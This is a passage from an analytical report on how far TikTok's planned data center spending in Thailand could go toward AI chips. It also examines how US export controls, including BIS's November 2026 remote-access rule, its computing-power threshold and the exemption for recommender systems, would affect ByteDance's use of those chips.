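ByteDance might also choose other chips. SemiAnalysis thought in 2025 that ByteDance might be using H20s to run its advertising system. The upper bound of 360,000 chips applies only if the chips cost at least as much as the B200s in the Aolani deal. The power estimate is less certain, because ordinary servers can use more electricity per dollar of equipment than B200 systems do.

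ByteDance's other spending also makes 360,000 chips look improbable, at least in the near term. The company planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026, according to a December 2025 South China Morning Post story that TechRepublic cited. At that rate, the whole Thai budget would cover almost two years of purchases. The comparison is rough because the $14 billion plan depended on Nvidia being allowed to sell the relevant chips in China.

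Finding enough space would be hard too. Bangkok had only 105 megawatts of data center capacity in operation in the second half of 2024, according to the property company Cushman & Wakefield. Skyline's and Bridge's newly approved projects would together add 334 megawatts, less than half of what 360,000 B200s would need. TikTok could still reach a very large number of chips over several years if landlords built enough capacity.

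Skyline's project shows why TikTok's money must be mainly for equipment. Skyline plans to spend 46.9 billion baht on 200 megawatts, according to Khaosod English, or about 235 million baht ($7 million) per megawatt. Bridge's project costs about 184 million baht per megawatt. Those prices cover a facility with power and cooling but cannot include many AI servers. The hardware in the Aolani deal would cost about 1.1 billion baht per megawatt, nearly five times as much as Skyline's facility.

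At Skyline's price, 842 billion baht would pay for about 3,600 megawatts of data centers. The Straits Times put the whole country's total at 3,400 megawatts, probably including planned sites, so TikTok is very unlikely to be spending most of the budget on buildings. If it built its own facilities at Skyline's price and filled them with B200s, the budget would cover about 300,000 chips instead of 360,000.

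## What US export controls allow ByteDance to use in Thailand

US export controls allow ByteDance to run ordinary servers in Thailand but restrict its use of advanced AI chips there. A supplier needs a US license to provide such chips to any ByteDance company, wherever it is based. Since 19 November 2026, renting more than a few hundred of the latest chips to ByteDance has also required a license, unless the chips run a system that recommends content or products. There is no public sign of a license for TikTok's Thai projects.

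### Buying chips

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these controls. They cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country. A sale of Nvidia chips between two companies in Thailand can therefore require a US license.

Since 17 November 2023, BIS has required a license to supply advanced AI chips to companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, its list of countries under a US arms embargo. The requirement also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. China is in the group, so the requirement applies to a Chinese parent's subsidiaries wherever they are located, including in Thailand, which is not in the group.

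TikTok System (Thailand), the company behind the 842-billion-baht expansion, almost certainly falls under this requirement because its ultimate parent, ByteDance, is headquartered in Beijing. The test depends on the location of the headquarters, so it does not matter that ByteDance's holding company is incorporated in the Cayman Islands. This conclusion is an inference from the requirement's wording, since BIS does not appear to have ruled publicly on the Thai company.

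For about a year, exporters were unsure whether the headquarters-based requirement still applied. In January 2025 the Biden administration incorporated the requirement for the most powerful chips into the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The government never enforced that rule and has now rescinded it. According to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026), BIS's announcement in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule left the industry confused about the older requirement.

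On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that exporters still needed a license to supply these items to companies with a Chinese parent, even outside China. BIS also told legitimate data center operators that they did not have to stop using or servicing chips they already had. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, the administration had left open the possibility of such shipments over the preceding year, and it is unclear how many chips were shipped.

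TikTok's first Thai project falls partly within that year, because the BOI approved it in January 2025 and expected operations to start in 2026. A supplier could have sold the project advanced chips without a license, but there is no evidence that one did. Any supplier that did may still face questions. The guidance pointed companies to the procedure for reporting their own violations, which a legal note on Mondaq describes as a possible sign of stricter enforcement.

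### Renting chips before November 2026

Renting chips was much easier. In 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that US controls did not bar data centers from giving customers remote access to chips that could not be exported to those customers without a license. A non-Chinese company could therefore buy chips, install them in Southeast Asia and rent them to ByteDance, as Aolani planned to do with 36,000 B200s in Malaysia.

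BIS had started to pay attention to remote users before it closed this route. In January 2026 it published a rule in the Federal Register (2026) on applications to sell China chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, a predecessor of the B200. Applicants must list any remote users who are located in China, Macau or six other countries, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of them. The buyer must also screen its customers to prevent unauthorized remote access.

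The legal status of the earlier rentals is now in dispute. In the November rule, BIS makes assertions about past data center deployments for Chinese customers that the law firm Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). One source of disagreement may be the wording of the older requirement, which applies to chips that are "for" a company with a Chinese parent. An operator that bought chips solely to serve ByteDance might have bought them "for" ByteDance, even though it kept ownership. This reading of "for" is an inference from the text of the May guidance, not a report of BIS's own argument. The operator could answer that the 2009 and 2014 opinions permitted exactly this kind of service.

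### The rule of November 2026

BIS released the new rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it applies even though BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027. It kept the headquarters-based requirement and added two others that matter for Thailand.

| License requirement | Since | When it applies in Thailand | Main exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
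| Headquarters | November 2023 | A supplier provides advanced AI chips to a ByteDance company | Limited license exceptions |
| Remote access | 19 November 2026 | A data center gives ByteDance a large volume of computing power from such chips | Commercial recommender systems |
| Destination | 19 November 2026 | A company sends such chips to Thailand or transfers them within it | Recipients with US headquarters, subject to reporting |

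BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out the remote-access requirement. An exporter needs a license if it knows that a data center anywhere in the world will use the chips to provide a "significant volume" of computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. A volume is significant if its aggregate total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of computing power, exceeds 12,000,000.

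Several provisions make the limit hard to avoid. BIS counts linked data centers together if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This could easily apply to TikTok, whose servers will be spread over several data centers. Switching chips from other customers to ByteDance also requires a license. Putting US chips inside a foreign-made server does not help either, because the usual allowance for small amounts of US content does not apply, according to Morrison Foerster.

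Operators must check who owns and controls their customers. A customer's name may not reveal its owner, as with Spring (SG), the ByteDance subsidiary that rents chips from Nscale in Norway. Under the new rule, an operator in Thailand would have to trace such a company's ownership to its ultimate parent.

Data centers that already provided Chinese-owned customers with more computing power than the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". In Thailand, the deadline matters only if an operator was already renting ByteDance that much computing power, and none is publicly known.

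Under the remote-access requirement, BIS will review applications case by case, without committing in advance to approve or refuse them. But its stated aim is to undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced AI models on US chips, so it would probably reject an application to train a large ByteDance model. An application to run a smaller commercial service might have a better chance.

The destination requirement covers Thailand, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning buyers may pass chips on to companies that are not allowed to have them. It applies whether or not the customer is Chinese. Siam AI's supplier, for example, would now need a license to provide it with new advanced chips, even if Siam AI rented them only to Thai firms. The requirement may not apply to DataSection's planned installation near Bangkok if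 its customer in the United States counts as the end user and has its headquarters there.

US companies are exempt from the destination requirement if the supplier files monthly reports, according to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). The remote-access requirement still applies to them. A US cloud company such as Oracle could bring advanced chips into Thailand for its other customers without a license, but would need one to rent ByteDance more than the threshold.

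### The exception for recommender systems

The remote-access requirement exempts "commercial recommender systems", which BIS says are typically used in online shopping and social media. BIS explains that these functions "do not pose the same national security threat". TikTok's main feed is a recommender system on a social media service, and TikTok Shop recommends products, so both fit the description closely.

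The boundaries are less clear for related systems. Advertising software also predicts what each user will respond to, so BIS might or might not treat it as a recommender. A chatbot that suggests products would be harder to fit under the exception if it could also write code or answer general questions. Operators would also need to know how to count a group of chips that ranks videos during the day and trains models at night.

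BIS attaches the exception to the remote-access requirement, so it probably does not remove the other two. If a TikTok company wanted to own advanced chips for ranking videos, its supplier would still need a license, both because of where ByteDance is headquartered and because of where the chips would go. The exception therefore helps ByteDance much more if it rents chips than if it owns them, but a TikTok company will presumably own the servers in the two approved projects.

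### How many chips the threshold allows

To calculate a chip's TPP, BIS multiplies the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers involved. An H100 can perform about 1,978 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 15,824. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Most chips within the threshold |
|---|---|---|
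| H100 | 15,824 | 758 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | about 333 |

These are small numbers for a company of ByteDance's size. Each system in the Aolani deal contains 72 chips, so four systems (288 chips) would stay within the threshold and five would exceed it. The full 36,000 B200s would have a combined TPP of almost 1.3 billion, 108 times the threshold.

At the Aolani deal's price of about $69,000 per chip, 333 B200s would cost about $23 million, less than 0.1% of the approved Thai budget of $25 billion. If ByteDance had planned to get even a modest share of its Thai computing power by renting such chips, the operator would now need a license unless the exception applied.

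A company limited to the threshold could still adapt existing models and train small ones, but it could not keep pace with the leading developers. In 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in training, 12,000,000 TPP corresponds to 750,000 trillion operations per second. If the company achieved 40% of that speed in practice, it would need just over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, the amount of training above which EU law presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risks. With 36,000 B200s working at the same efficiency, it would need less than four days.

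### Four uses of TikTok's Thai servers

What ByteDance may do depends on the task and on who owns the chips. The assessments below are inferences from the three requirements and assume that ByteDance rents from a non-Chinese company.

| Use | A TikTok company owns the hardware | ByteDance rents the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Storing videos | No license under these rules if the servers contain no advanced AI chips | The same |
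| Ranking TikTok's feed | License needed for advanced AI chips | Probably exempt from the remote-access requirement |
| Running a chatbot | License needed for advanced AI chips | License needed above the threshold |
| Training a large model | License needed for advanced AI chips | License needed, since the work would almost certainly exceed the threshold |

In all three cases where ByteDance rents advanced chips, the operator's supplier may separately need a license to send them to Thailand.

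Storage uses disks, memory and ordinary processors, and TikTok could spend the whole 842 billion baht on such equipment without triggering any of the three requirements.

The rule could change ByteDance's choices most for ranking the feed. Large recommender systems often run on GPUs, and ByteDance now has a reason to rent them instead of buying them. A US-headquartered cloud company would be the easiest supplier, because it could use the exclusion from the destination requirement as well. If ByteDance preferred to own its hardware, it could use less powerful chips that fall outside the controls, though they would be somewhat slower or less efficient.

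BIS says it wants to prevent both training and running advanced models, and a chatbot runs a trained model to answer users. ByteDance could still serve a chatbot from a few hundred rented B200s without a remote-access license. That might be enough for a small model or a limited Thai service, but probably not for a popular product across Southeast Asia. The same limit would apply to BytePlus if it rented chips to sell AI services to Thai businesses, because its ultimate parent is ByteDance.

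ByteDance would face the greatest obstacles in training a large model. Before November, it could have rented tens of thousands of B200s in Thailand for this, if it had found an operator with enough chips and power. Now the operator would need a license, which BIS has good reason to refuse.

### Arguments over remote access

The main argument for the rule is that renting chips defeated the purpose of the export controls. The United States restricted chip sales to ByteDance because of what Chinese companies could do with the chips, and they can train the same model on rented chips as on chips they own. BIS's announcement (2026) presented the rule as treating remote access more like physical shipments. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, made a similar case in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), calling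 the rule an important step in protecting the US lead in AI.

This argument is convincing for large-scale training, since Aolani's plan would have let ByteDance use 36,000 chips that its own subsidiaries could not buy without a license. An important difference between renting and owning, however, is that an operator can cut off a tenant that breaks the rules, whereas a chip that reaches China is almost impossible to recover. A government could therefore argue for monitored rental instead of a low threshold, and BIS could allow it under the case-by-case review.

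Critics can object that the rule burdens companies that have nothing to do with China. Operators must investigate who owns their customers and track how those customers use the chips, and suppliers need licenses for most non-US buyers in five countries. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) lists compliance costs, enforcement capacity and the choice of countries among the questions the rule raises. If BIS processes applications slowly, Thai cloud companies could lose customers to US competitors that can bring in chips without a license.

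The rule could also reduce US chipmakers' sales. The hardware in the Aolani deal alone was worth about $2.5 billion, and the buyer wanted it mainly to rent to ByteDance. But while advanced chips remain scarce, Nvidia may be able to sell the same chips to someone else, so the immediate loss could be small.

A longer-term worry is that ByteDance and other Chinese companies will turn to Chinese chips, giving Chinese chipmakers more money and experience. ByteDance could install these chips in Thailand if it could get enough of them. How much the rule strengthens China's chip industry therefore depends on whether Chinese chipmakers can increase production, which US controls also try to limit. For example, the November rule makes it harder for chip designers with Chinese parent companies to have advanced chips made by foreign manufacturers.

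The rule's authorship was also unusual. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." This does not change the rule's legal force, but companies may find it harder to predict how BIS will interpret provisions it did not write.

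### Reactions and possible changes

China's Commerce Ministry responded on 17 November 2026 by warning of countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The Thai government and ByteDance do not appear to have responded publicly by early December. Aolani and Bridge Data Centres have not announced any change to their plans because of the rule.

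Thailand has reason to take enforcement seriously even though the license requirements apply to companies. BIS will monitor countries that tolerate evasion, and they could face consequences such as import restrictions, tighter licensing and a lower status in the US export control system. BIS could also put individual companies on the Entity List, which restricts their access to US goods and technology. These measures could affect Thai exporters and data centers that have no connection to TikTok.

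BIS could still revise the rule after the comment period. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies comment on the threshold and the method for combining linked data centers. Doubling the threshold would allow an operator in Thailand to rent ByteDance about 667 B200s without a remote-access license, less than 2% of the number in the Aolani deal. If BIS instead counted each data center separately, ByteDance could rent up to 333 at each site, so its total would depend largely on how many sites it could find.
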